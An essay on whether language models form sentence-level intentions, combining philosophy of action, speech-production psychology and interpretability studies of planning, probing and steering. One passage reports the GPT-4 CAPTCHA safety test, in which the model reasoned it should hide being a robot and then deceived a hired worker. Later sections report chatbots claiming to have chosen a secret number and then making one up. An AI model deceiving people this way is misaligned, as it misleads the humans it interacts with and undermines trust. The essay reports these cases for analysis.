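# Do language models have sentence-level intentions behind their outputs?

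## What would it mean for a language model to intend a sentence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People tend to read a chatbot's replies as they read each other's, as things somebody meant. Whether a model intends to say something before it produces a sentence is partly a philosophical question, because the answer depends on what counts as an intention. It is also a question for interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside models.

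Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and Claude answers "Austin". A person would have had a reason for giving that answer. Frankish (2024) says in *What are large language models doing* that people answer questions because they want to help and believe their words express what the other person wants to know. Did Claude mean anything before it produced the first word, and if so, what?

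Something did happen in between. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older version of the company's model Claude, handled this question, activity inside it represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and this then connected to the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. But an intermediate step in working out an answer is not obviously an intention to say it, and a one-word reply is a poor test anyway, because a single word needs no organising.

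### How a model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't replace the list. It reads the numbers, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and an activation is the list of numbers at one position and one layer. If $h_{\ell,i}$ stands for the activation at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

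$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ adds at position } i).$$

Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, a mechanism that lets one position use what the model has computed at earlier positions. This is how the end of the question about Dallas can use the word "Dallas" several tokens back. Attention only works backwards, so no position can use a token that does not exist yet.

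After the last layer the model turns the activation at the final position into a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top-scoring tokens. A sampling procedure then picks one token. It may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), draw at random from the $k$ most probable (top-k sampling), or draw at random from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold (nucleus sampling). The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so a twenty-word sentence takes at least twenty rounds.

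Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model makes no choice when it generates text by sampling. The same prompt can yield different replies, but the variation comes from a random draw, and the system doesn't deliberate or commit itself to an outcome. This seems right about the draw, but it doesn't settle whether the model intends a sentence, because anything the model represents about its coming sentence would be in the activations that produce the probabilities, before the draw. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, and one can still ask whether the model intended the sentence it produced.

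### Intention, aboutness and the choice of a word

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean something much broader than intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry defines it as the power of mental states to be about things. Beliefs, hopes, fears and intentions all have it, but an intention is also a plan to do something. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. Both are about beer and the fridge, but only the intention would lead someone to go and buy beer.

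Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but if a list and the basket disagree, the shopper corrects the basket, while the detective corrects his list. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains this contrast as one of "direction of fit". Claude's representation of Texas looks like an entry on the detective's list, since it records where Dallas is.

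It is disputed whether such a state is about Texas for the model itself. Keshet compares models to a thermometer that reads 22°C, where the reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Even if the state is about Texas for the model, that is not enough to show that the model has an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

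Anscombe argues that people act intentionally when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to what they do. In Anscombe's example, a man is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, and he says he is pumping water. When asked why he is pumping, he says he is refilling the house's supply. His answers show that he does each thing for the sake of the next. He also knows what he is doing without having to watch himself.

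In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from planning. People settle in advance what they will do, sometimes between options they find equally attractive, and the plan then guides what they do later. Desires don't work this way. Someone who knows there is time for only one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot reasonably intend both. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) borrows the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, "choice with commitment", and lists three roles that Bratman gives an intention. An intention makes the agent work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to track whether the attempt is succeeding.

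Bratman treats an intention as a distinct state of mind, but Anscombe doubts that an inner act behind an action is what makes it intentional. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry explains, she also denies that an intention causes an action in the way a push causes a fall. Searching a model for a state that precedes and produces a sentence assumes Bratman's view. On Anscombe's view, failing to find such a state would show little about whether the model has intentions, since people might not have one either.

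Intentions also differ in scale. *Psychomatics* (2024) distinguishes distal intentions, such as cooking a lasagna, from proximal ones, such as gathering the ingredients, and both from the motor intentions that turn goals into physical movements. Text has a rough equivalent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and asked a freelance worker to solve it. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, prompted to reason in writing, wrote that it should not reveal that it was one, and then deceived the worker in its reply. Solving the CAPTCHA was an aim that people had given it for the whole conversation. Hiding that it was a robot in the next reply is closer to an intention for a sentence, and picking each token of that reply is on a smaller scale still. Evidence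 at one scale doesn't carry over to the others, because a system could pursue a goal through a long conversation while making up every sentence as it went along.

### The six criteria

A sentence-level intention is an internal state that forms before a sentence is written, is about the sentence as a whole, and guides the choice of its words. Six criteria make this definition testable.

1. *Scope.* The state concerns the whole sentence, meaning what the sentence is to say or do. It need not fix every word. Bratman's skilled basketball player intends a jump shot without separately intending to stop on the left foot, though the shot requires it.
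2. *Timing.* The state exists before the sentence begins, like the future-directed intentions that Bratman takes as the basic case. This is a narrow demand. People can wave an arm intentionally without planning to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a sentence that failed on timing might still be intentional in a looser sense.
3. *Causal role.* Had the state been different, the sentence would have been different. Bratman calls intentions "conduct-controlling", which is more than one can say of a wish.
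4. *Separateness.* The state is distinct from the words, from the model's information about the world and from the rest of its activity. Bratman likewise refuses to reduce intentions to bundles of beliefs and desires. Without this criterion the question becomes trivial. *Intention Collapse* (2026), for instance, uses "intention" for everything present before an utterance, which language then squeezes into a few words, and in that sense any program that computes before it prints has intentions.
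5. *Guidance.* The state shapes the words along the way, so that they lead where the sentence is going. Mere causing is too weak, as an old puzzle in the philosophy of action shows: a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, the intention makes him nervous, and the nerves make him shake. His intention caused the shaking and did not guide it. *What's the plan?* (2026) builds the same idea into its account of planning in text, which requires forward planning (representing the target word early) and backward planning (choosing the words in between so that they reach it).
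6. *Access.* The model can report the state, and the report depends on the state. The criterion descends from Anscombe's point that people know what they are doing without observing it.

A model can meet the access criterion with a fluent report that is wrong. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, but Claude's explanation of its method is that it carries the one. An intention may also exist without being reportable. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that language models have the intentions that meaning requires, but it holds that a human speaker can have an implicit intention and be unable to put it into words. A state that met the first five criteria and failed on access would therefore look more like an unreportable intention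 than the absence of one.

Williams uses a partly different list of five marks: directive function, distality (how far ahead the intention extends), abstraction, commitment and planning. The obvious omission from the six criteria is commitment in the sense of resistance to second thoughts, but there is little time for second thoughts within a single sentence.

A receptionist rings a patient because the dentist will be away on Thursday. While the phone rings, she already means to tell him that his appointment has moved to Friday (timing), and that message is larger than any single word she will use for it (scope). If she had read Monday in the diary, she would have said Monday (causal role). She could know about the change without intending to mention it, and she could convey it in many different wordings (separateness). When he answers, she says, "The dentist is away on Thursday, so I've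 put you down for Friday at ten." The first half prepares for the second, and if she slipped and said "Tuesday", she would correct herself (guidance). If a colleague had asked what the call was about before the patient picked up, she would have told them (access). Her own account may overstate how much of the sentence she had prepared, since how much speakers really prepare is an empirical question, but the example shows what a clear case would look like.

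A thermostat easily meets some of the criteria. Its setting exists before the heating comes on, which satisfies timing, and a different setting would make the heating behave differently, which satisfies causal role. A digital model even displays its target, which gives it a minimal kind of access. But a thermostat has no representation of a course of action with parts. It compares two temperatures and switches the heating on or off, and it does nothing now to prepare for something later. Philosophers of action recognise a category of goal-directed behaviour that falls short of intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action places a spider's movements in that category, and a thermostat hardly qualifies even for that.

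A chess program has the opposite problem. Before moving, it searches through possible continuations and can print the best line it has found, such as eight moves ending in the capture of a queen. The line has scope, it comes before the moves, and anyone can read it off the screen. Yet a simple program plays the first move and then searches again from the new position, so erasing the printed line between turns would not change the game. The search explains the current move, but the stored line does not produce the later ones, even when they match it exactly. A language model could likewise have a forecast of its own sentence in its activations that has no influence on the words.

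### Reading a state and showing that the model uses it

A finished text often doesn't show whether the system that wrote it planned ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways to complete a rhyming couplet. A planner chooses the rhyme word in advance and writes towards it, while an improviser writes token by token and finds a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. Both may produce the same line. Some researchers still prefer to work from behaviour. Ward and colleagues (2024) define intention formally, in a way that lets an observer infer a system's intentions from what it does. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal patterns to beliefs or intentions is too fragile a method unless it is anchored in behaviour. But behaviour alone is weak evidence of the intention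 behind a single sentence, and most of the relevant experiments use one of two tools for examining a model's internals.

The first tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one property from activations. To build one, researchers run a model on many texts, save the activations at a chosen layer and position, and label each with the property of interest, such as whether a statement is true. They train the classifier to find a weighted sum of the activations that separates the labels, then test it on new texts. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can pick up, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, the noise of a car engine tells a listener roughly how fast the car is going, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the car. A probe for a coming rhyme can mislead researchers in this way. If a line of verse has just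 ended in "fright", the activation there almost certainly carries the sound of "fright", and a probe may predict "night" from that sound alone, whether or not the model has settled on a rhyme.

Steering, the second tool, tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers add a chosen direction $v$ to the activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and watch how the output changes. Often they work with features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable concept. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the question about Dallas, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so the model was using that intermediate step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports multiplying the features for one rhyme by −3 and those for another by 7, after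 which the larger models switched to the new rhyme. Changes this large may put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, in which case the result shows only that the direction can change the output.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines the two kinds of evidence separately. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activation with one from a run that would end in a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme. Since the replacement comes from the model's own activity, this test partly avoids the worry about unnatural interventions. It doesn't show that the state guides the rest of the line, because a state could determine the last word without changing any earlier word. An experimenter therefore has to check the words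 in between as well.

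## Do people have a whole sentence in mind before they say it?

The receptionist knew what her call was about before the patient answered, but she probably did not have all fifteen words of her sentence ready. Psychologists who have measured how much speakers prepare find that it is often less than people assume. It would be odd to require more preparation from a language model than from ordinary speakers.

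### From message to sound

Levelt (1989), in *Speaking*, describes speech as a series of steps, each turning one kind of mental representation into another. His main example is a real college interview in which an academic asks whether Othello is a tragedy of circumstance or of character. After a long silence, the applicant says, "I don't know the way ... play well enough sir."

The first step is a communicative intention, which Levelt (1993) takes to be an intention that the speaker wants the hearer to recognise. The applicant had already told another interviewer that he knew little about Othello. Levelt thinks the applicant spent the silence deciding whether to point this out or politely admit his ignorance again. He chose to admit it, and then had to select information that would convey it. He chose to say that he didn't know the play well enough, which left the academic to infer that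 he couldn't answer. He also had to arrange this information for his listener. The academic had just mentioned Othello, so "play" was enough to identify it, and the new point, how well he knew it, went near the end with the stress on "well". Levelt calls the result a preverbal message, a structured thought that does not yet contain words.

The next steps turn the message into language. The speaker finds words that match parts of the message, at first retrieving only their meaning and grammar. "Know", for instance, needs a knower and something known, which helps to structure the sentence. The speaker retrieves the sounds afterwards. The applicant's slip suggests that these are separate steps. "Way" was not part of what he meant, and Levelt suspects that he blended the sounds of "well" and "play" when he had yet to say either word. The muscles then produce the planned speech sounds at about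 fifteen a second.

Levelt holds that speakers check their words both before and after saying them, by inspecting the words they have planned and listening to the ones they have spoken. He gives the example of someone who said "is a v-, a horizontal line", apparently catching "vertical" after a single sound. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 spontaneous repairs and found that speakers usually break off as soon as they notice a problem, although they tend to finish a word if it is correct. To reject "vertical", the speaker must compare it with something, which in Levelt's model is the message.

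In Levelt's model, people can start speaking before they have composed a whole message or sentence, because the steps overlap. A speaker can put one fragment of a message into words while still working out the next. The applicant may have said "I" because the silence had become awkward, before he had decided on the rest. The model in *Speaking* therefore requires an intention before the first word but doesn't specify how complete the message must be by then. *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation* contrasts having all the information ready before starting to speak with preparing and updating the message while talking.

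### How far ahead speakers plan

If speakers prepare part of a sentence before they start, making that part harder should delay the start. Smith and Wheeldon (1999) used this idea in *High level processing scope in spoken sentence production*, in which people described pictures moving on a screen. Speakers took longer to begin when the first phrase was longer. *Lexical availability and grammatical encoding scope during spoken sentence production*, by Wheeldon, Ohlson and colleagues, gives two examples of this type of sentence, "The dog and the hat move above the fork and the tree" and "The dog moves above the hat and the fork and the tree". Both mention the same four things, but the first opens with a longer phrase. Hardy, Segaert and Wheeldon (2021) found the same delay in both young and older adults in *Age-related effects on lexical, but not syntactic, processes during sentence production*.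 If speakers always prepared the entire sentence, the length of its first phrase should make little difference. Before speaking, they seem to choose the words of the first phrase and do much less work on the rest of the sentence.

Smith and Wheeldon (2001) found a similar result for grammar. Speakers in their study started speaking about 50 milliseconds sooner when they had recently used the same sentence structure, but the benefit seemed limited to the structure of the first phrase.

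Speakers plan the meanings of words further ahead than their sounds. In an experiment by Meyer (1996), which Ferreira and Swets (2002) describe in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Dutch speakers heard a distracting word as they prepared a sentence with two nouns. A distractor related in meaning to either noun delayed them, but one related in sound interfered only if it resembled the first noun. The speakers had apparently selected both nouns but prepared the pronunciation of only the first.

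Speakers sometimes plan a later word before an earlier one. In six experiments by Momma, speakers retrieved a verb at the end of a sentence before they began speaking when the sentence opened with the thing the event happens to, but not when it opened with somebody performing an action. For example, a speaker saying "The ice in the glass is melting" would choose "melting" before saying "ice" and before choosing "glass".

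Ferreira and Swets showed 96 people addition problems such as 21 + 26 and had them state the sum in one of three ways: by itself, at the start of a sentence ("Forty-seven is the answer"), or at the end ("The answer is forty-seven"). People using the last form could have said "The answer is" immediately and done the arithmetic meanwhile, but they didn't start any sooner than the others. On problems that needed no carrying, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to begin, and harder sums delayed them similarly.

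In a second experiment, fifty people answered in the form "The answer is ..." and heard a beep if they began too late, with a shrinking bar on the screen showing the time left. They started after 634 milliseconds on problems that had previously taken almost 2.3 seconds, and they still got 96% right. They also drew out the words "the answer is" when the sum was hard, so they must have been calculating as they talked. Yet they began after 621 milliseconds when the last digit was easy to work out and after 647 when it was hard. So even under time pressure, the difficulty of the very end of the sentence had a small effect on when they started speaking.

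Ferreira and Swets conclude that people partly control how far ahead they plan. Konopka (2011), in *Planning ahead*, likewise reports that the extent of planning varies widely, but that speakers have at least a piece of the message they can express and a place to begin. The arithmetic experiments are limited because the experimenters supplied the sentence and the speakers only had to fill in a number. Still, the hurried speakers began to state the answer before they had finished working it out, so they intended to state it without yet knowing what it was. An intention can therefore determine what a sentence is meant to do while leaving some of its content open.

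### Does a finished message come first?

In all of these experiments, the experimenter supplies the message, as a picture or a sum. The results can show how much of a given message people put into words before speaking, but not that people normally have a definite message before they start looking for words. Dennett (1991) doubts that they do in *Consciousness Explained*.

Dennett objects that Levelt's model leaves too much to its first step, forming the message. If the message is already precise enough to determine the sentence, then much of what a theory of speaking should explain is how that message was composed. He proposes instead a "pandemonium" of many small processes that produce words and phrases at the same time, without first being given a message to express. Most of these fragments go unused. Others combine, and half-formed aims compete alongside them, so that an aim may attract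 suitable words or a handy phrase may strengthen an aim. Suppose someone in a quarrel wants to say something cutting. A phrase comes to mind, seems to fit, and they say it. They had a vague hostile purpose beforehand, but they may have settled on this particular complaint only as they found the words. On Dennett's view, a specific intention can be as much a result of this process as a cause of it.

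This disagrees with Levelt on a point that experiments could settle. In Levelt's model, how easily a word comes to mind can't directly change the message, though a speaker can revise the message after inspecting inner or spoken words. Levelt accepts that evidence of a direct effect would count against him, and reports that the evidence up to 1989 was negative. Ferreira and Swets describe a result by Bock (1986) that comes close to such an effect. When describing a picture of lightning hitting a church, people who had just seen the word "worship" tended to start with the church. The word changed how they built the sentence but not the event they reported, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

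Dennett's picture also has a difficulty, because most of what people say is relevant to what they were asked. Something must favour the relevant fragments over the rest, and the more precisely it selects them, the more it resembles Levelt's message. There is no reason why all speech should work the same way. The applicant's polite evasion fits Levelt's account quite well, while a remark blurted out in a quarrel fits Dennett's better.

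### Hearing oneself say something else

If speakers have a clear message to check their words against, they should notice at once when the wrong word comes out. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested this by making people hear themselves say something they had not said. (Researchers have since tried something similar with a language model, by putting words into its reply.)

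Seventy-eight Swedish speakers wore sound-isolating headsets and took a Stroop test, in which they named the colour of the letters and ignored the colour word they spelled. The experimenter secretly recorded some of their answers. On four of the 250 trials, when the speaker said "grå" (grey), the headset blocked the sound and played the speaker's own recorded "grön" (green), or the other way round. The screen then showed the question "What did you say?"

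The researchers analysed 155 of these exchanges. Even counting vague suspicions, speakers noticed only 32% of the exchanges in which the recording closely matched the timing of their own word. In 85% of all unnoticed exchanges, speakers took the inserted word to be their own. Lind and colleagues infer that people work out what they have said partly by listening to themselves. In a companion paper, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, they call this "self-comprehension" and agree with theorists who hold that the meaning of an utterance need not be fully clear to the speaker beforehand.

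Meekings and colleagues (2015) replied that speakers had noticed about 73% of the exchanges across all trials. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, answer that people who have caught one exchange start listening for others, so they had left out the later trials. The figure for each speaker's first exchange alone was 38%. This is a good answer, but an experiment with single colour words can't settle whether the result extends beyond the Stroop test. Meekings and colleagues point out that the test makes people prepare two competing words, which may leave them with less attention for checking their speech. Lind and colleagues think the test makes checking unusually easy, because the speaker has just seen the correct answer.

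There is another problem with using this result as evidence against prior intentions. In 35 of the 91 unnoticed exchanges, speakers reported the inserted word when asked what they had said. In another 42, they treated it as a slip and corrected it, for instance by saying "I mean gray". In those 42 cases, speakers knew which word they had meant to say, even though they were wrong about which one they had said. They may have remembered their intention, or they may have remembered the colour on the screen and inferred what they had intended. Either way, the experiment is much better evidence that people can be wrong about their words than that they had no intention before speaking.

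### What people can report

People also misreport why they said something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across the word pairs, such cues doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, people seldom mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

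But some of them may have been right. If 10% give the target answer without a cue and 20% give it with one, then roughly half of the cued people who gave it would probably have done so anyway. Smith and Miller (1978) made the related objection that the cue's effect shows up only in a comparison between groups, which no participant could see. Nisbett and Wilson also limit their claim to the processes that produce behaviour, and accept that people know their own plans better than observers do. Somebody can know that they are about to recommend Tide without knowing why that brand came to mind.

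A separate question is whether people can have a complete thought before finding words for it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what was in their experience just before the beep, and an interviewer questions them about it in detail, usually within a day. Some report what he calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought without words or images. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) give the example of a woman who was wondering, without words, whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) studied thirty students and found such thoughts in about 22% of samples, compared with 26% for inner speech.

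If these reports are accurate, people can be aware of having something much like Levelt's preverbal message. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who debated the method with Hurlburt in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), doubts that even careful interviews can rule out memory errors and the influence of the interviewer's questions. Peter Carruthers has suggested that people may infer the thought from their situation so quickly that they think they are observing it. A random beep also rarely catches someone about to speak, so the samples are at most evidence that wordless thoughts occur, and they are little evidence of how often one precedes a sentence.

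### How people do on the six criteria

The evidence for intentions behind human speech is strongest on causal role and separateness. People answer differently when told to name the colour of the letters instead of reading the word, so what they set out to do clearly affects what they say. When someone has a name on the tip of their tongue, they know whom they mean but can't produce the sounds, which would be hard to explain if the intention were just the words. Dennett's account weakens the case for separateness where the speaker's purpose is vague and the words help to settle it.

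People less reliably meet the timing and scope criteria together. Speakers usually have some purpose before they say the first word, and it may well cover the whole sentence in outline. But they have often planned the detailed wording of little more than the first phrase, though they prepare more when they have time or when a mistake would be serious. This is a good reason to define the scope criterion so that an intention doesn't have to specify every word.

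Momma's findings on early verb planning and Levelt's on self-repair both suggest that speakers guide their speech towards something as they talk. This guidance is imperfect, since speakers accepted many of the words that Lind and colleagues slipped in, but it can still be real.

Access is the most uneven. People can generally say what they are about to talk about, but they are much worse at saying why, or sometimes even which word they have just spoken.

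## Where could a plan be kept when text is written one token at a time?

A speaker halfway through a sentence still has some idea of where it is going. A language model runs a new computation for each token, so a natural objection is that it has nowhere to keep a plan from one token to the next.

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, turn this objection into a proof. They imagine a user who asks a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors without saying which. The chatbot replies that it has chosen. If that were true, some hidden fact about its choice should make one answer much more likely than the other two. But in a standard model, the text so far completely determines the activations. Chance enters only when the sampling procedure draws a token, and that token then becomes part of the text. Anyone who has the model and the text can therefore work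 out the activations, so looking at them directly adds nothing:

$$I(\text{State}_t;\, Y_t \mid X_1, \ldots, X_t) = 0.$$

Here $X_1, \ldots, X_t$ are the tokens so far, $Y_t$ is the next output, and $I$ measures how much the state would help someone who already knows the tokens predict that output. Jahrens and Martinetz conclude that the model can't have made a private choice. They add that training discourages one, because some people in this conversation would have picked rock and others paper, and a model that learns to imitate all of them has to leave every option possible.

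Models do fail tests of this kind. Jahrens and Martinetz asked ChatGPT to think of an actor for a game of twenty questions, then generated three continuations of the same conversation. In two of them the actor was Keanu Reeves, and in the third ChatGPT said it wasn't. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4. They asked about each number 200 times in separate conversations. If a model always has exactly one number in mind, its rates of answering "yes" across the ten numbers must add up to 1, however it picks the number. Seven models never said yes. One version of GPT-4o had a total close to 1, largely from saying yes to 7, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3.

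These were older models, but the problem persists. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT claimed to have picked a secret number in all five games. When asked for the number afterwards, it made one up in four games and said it had forgotten in the other.

A longer game is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about an object it had supposedly chosen, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, but it also did so in 79% of games when the researchers named the object for it at every step. Most of the contradictions in the original games would therefore probably have happened even if GPT-4o had chosen an object.

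### What carries over from one token to the next

The equation is correct, but it rules out only a state that the text leaves undetermined, and a plan can be fully determined by the text. Even if the diary and her habits completely determined what the receptionist was going to tell the patient, she would still intend to tell him. Jahrens and Martinetz require a thought to be unpredictable so that their definition excludes reflexes and fixed biases, which makes sense for a secret choice between equally good options. The causal role criterion doesn't require unpredictability, and researchers can test whether a state meets that criterion by changing the activations while keeping the text the same.

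A state that the text determines can also stay available while the model writes. Suppose a model has just read a twenty-token question, and its middle layers compute something about the coming reply at position 20. Each layer also produces a "key" and a "value" for that position. The key lets later positions find it, and the value is the information they get from it. When the model writes tokens 21, 22 and so on, attention at each new position can read the values from position 20. Because attention only works backwards, the new tokens can't alter those values, so a plan stored there would stay the same until the sentence is finished. This differs from the chess program described earlier, which never reuses its old line of moves.

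Software usually stores these keys and values in a cache to save time. Deleting the cache would not change the output, since the model would recompute the same activations at position 20 from the same text. In ordinary use, then, the cache holds nothing that the text doesn't determine. *Latent Introspection* (2026) separates the two by steering the model towards a concept such as "cat" while it processes earlier text, then turning the steering off before it generates anything. The words are the same as they would be without steering, but the cache is different, so any effect on what the model writes next must come through the cache.

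A model can work out only so much in this way, because a layer at a new position can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. Layer 10 at position 21, for example, cannot use something that first appears in layer 30 at position 20. Jahrens and Martinetz point out that this limits a chain of unwritten steps to the depth of the network. A model can get around the limit by writing down its reasoning before it replies, and it could record a secret number in the same way, but the plan is then kept in the text.

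### When the model samples a different token

The objection is right when the text so far leaves several continuations likely. Jahrens and Martinetz describe a model that has to solve $x^2 - 4x + 3 = 0$ and might use either the quadratic formula or factoring. Until it has sampled the words that show which method it will use, it can only prepare for both or risk preparing for the wrong one. But it could still have a state about solving the equation before anything settles the method, just as the hurried speakers in Ferreira and Swets's experiment intended to state a sum that they had not finished working out. In rock, paper, scissors, a model might similarly have a state about announcing a choice before it has made one.

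*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that swapping one token for a likely alternative can change the whole outcome of a text. A story might be about a hotel or a spaceship depending on a single sampled token. If this happened at words that seem unimportant, it might suggest that the model settles the outcome as it writes. But a model could also have a plan and drop it when an unexpected token makes it hard to carry out.

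*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected ending is "an accountant". Given the right article, models with more than 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) produced the expected word over 80% of the time. When the researchers forced the wrong article, the best models still produced that word 30–40% of the time, resulting in phrases like "a accountant". In the remaining cases, the model may have lost very little of the meaning, because "a bookkeeper" means much the same thing.

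A similar but more revealing test used numbers. A model told that there were five dogs and four left should continue "Now there is 1". When the researchers forced the wrong verb, the smaller models kept the correct number and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, often changed the number to agree with the verb, which made the sentence grammatical but false. The receptionist would instead have corrected her slip and kept her message.

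*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that sampling a new ending from partway through a model's answers to exam questions sharply lowered its score, and interprets this as a sign that the model had committed to one line of reasoning. But the original endings were also sampled at random, and new samples from the same probabilities should do equally well on average. The drop probably has to do with how the researchers produced or selected the two sets of answers.

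### Preparing for later or helping by accident

Each position's own task is only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why training would lead a model to store anything for later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later. For example, a model that works out that it is reading a recipe can use that fact for the next word and again ten words later.

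The difference comes from how training works. Let $\ell_j$ be the model's error in predicting the token after position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be its weights as used at position $i$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ according to how they affect the total error $\ell$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big).$$

The first term improves the prediction at position $i$ itself. The second changes the computation at $i$ to improve later predictions, and is the source of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the second term. These models can still read earlier positions through attention, so they can use breadcrumbs, but their training does not reward preparing for later tokens.

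They first tried an artificial task. The model received a random number at each position and occasionally had to add up a sine function of the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrived didn't help with the current output, but an ordinary model learned to do it anyway. When one position in ten required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

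On ordinary English, normal training did only slightly better than myopic training. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an average error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs. In a second set of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about them.

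Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, later trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger difference, with an error of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. The myopic models represented simple grammar almost as well, so they were apparently missing something that makes a story coherent. Rofin and colleagues also describe a third explanation, which is that a model uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute something where it is useless only because it learned to compute it where it was useful.

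Rofin and colleagues then studied Google's Gemma 2 and asked which of its features help a simple linear predictor guess tokens up to five places ahead. These tended to be the features whose effect was mostly on the next token. They see this as strong evidence that looking ahead comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning. It is good evidence about typical text, but averaging could easily hide planning that happens only when a task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the task matters. Information about later tokens faded steadily with distance in models trained on strings from a formal grammar, but it stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths.

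In a normal model, storing information for later and predicting the next token also seem to interfere with each other slightly. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, gave models an extra step at each token, so that one set of activations predicted the next token and another carried information forward. This lowered the average error by 0.04 to 0.07. Compared with models that used the extra step for both jobs, the improvement was about 0.02.

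None of this settles whether a given state is a plan. The stored sines contain information about the input that may be useful later, but no aim for the output. Breadcrumbs, however, could guide a sentence. If a model represented the message "the appointment has moved" to choose the first word, then read the same state to choose the others, that state would be a breadcrumb but would still function as an intention.

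### How much of the coming text one state reveals

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to recover the next few tokens from a single activation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the activation should yield "New" and then "York". Their best method copied the activation into a second run of GPT-J, after a short artificial prompt that they had trained to bring out the activation's contents. This predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of token pairs. Accuracy was highest for activations from the middle layers.

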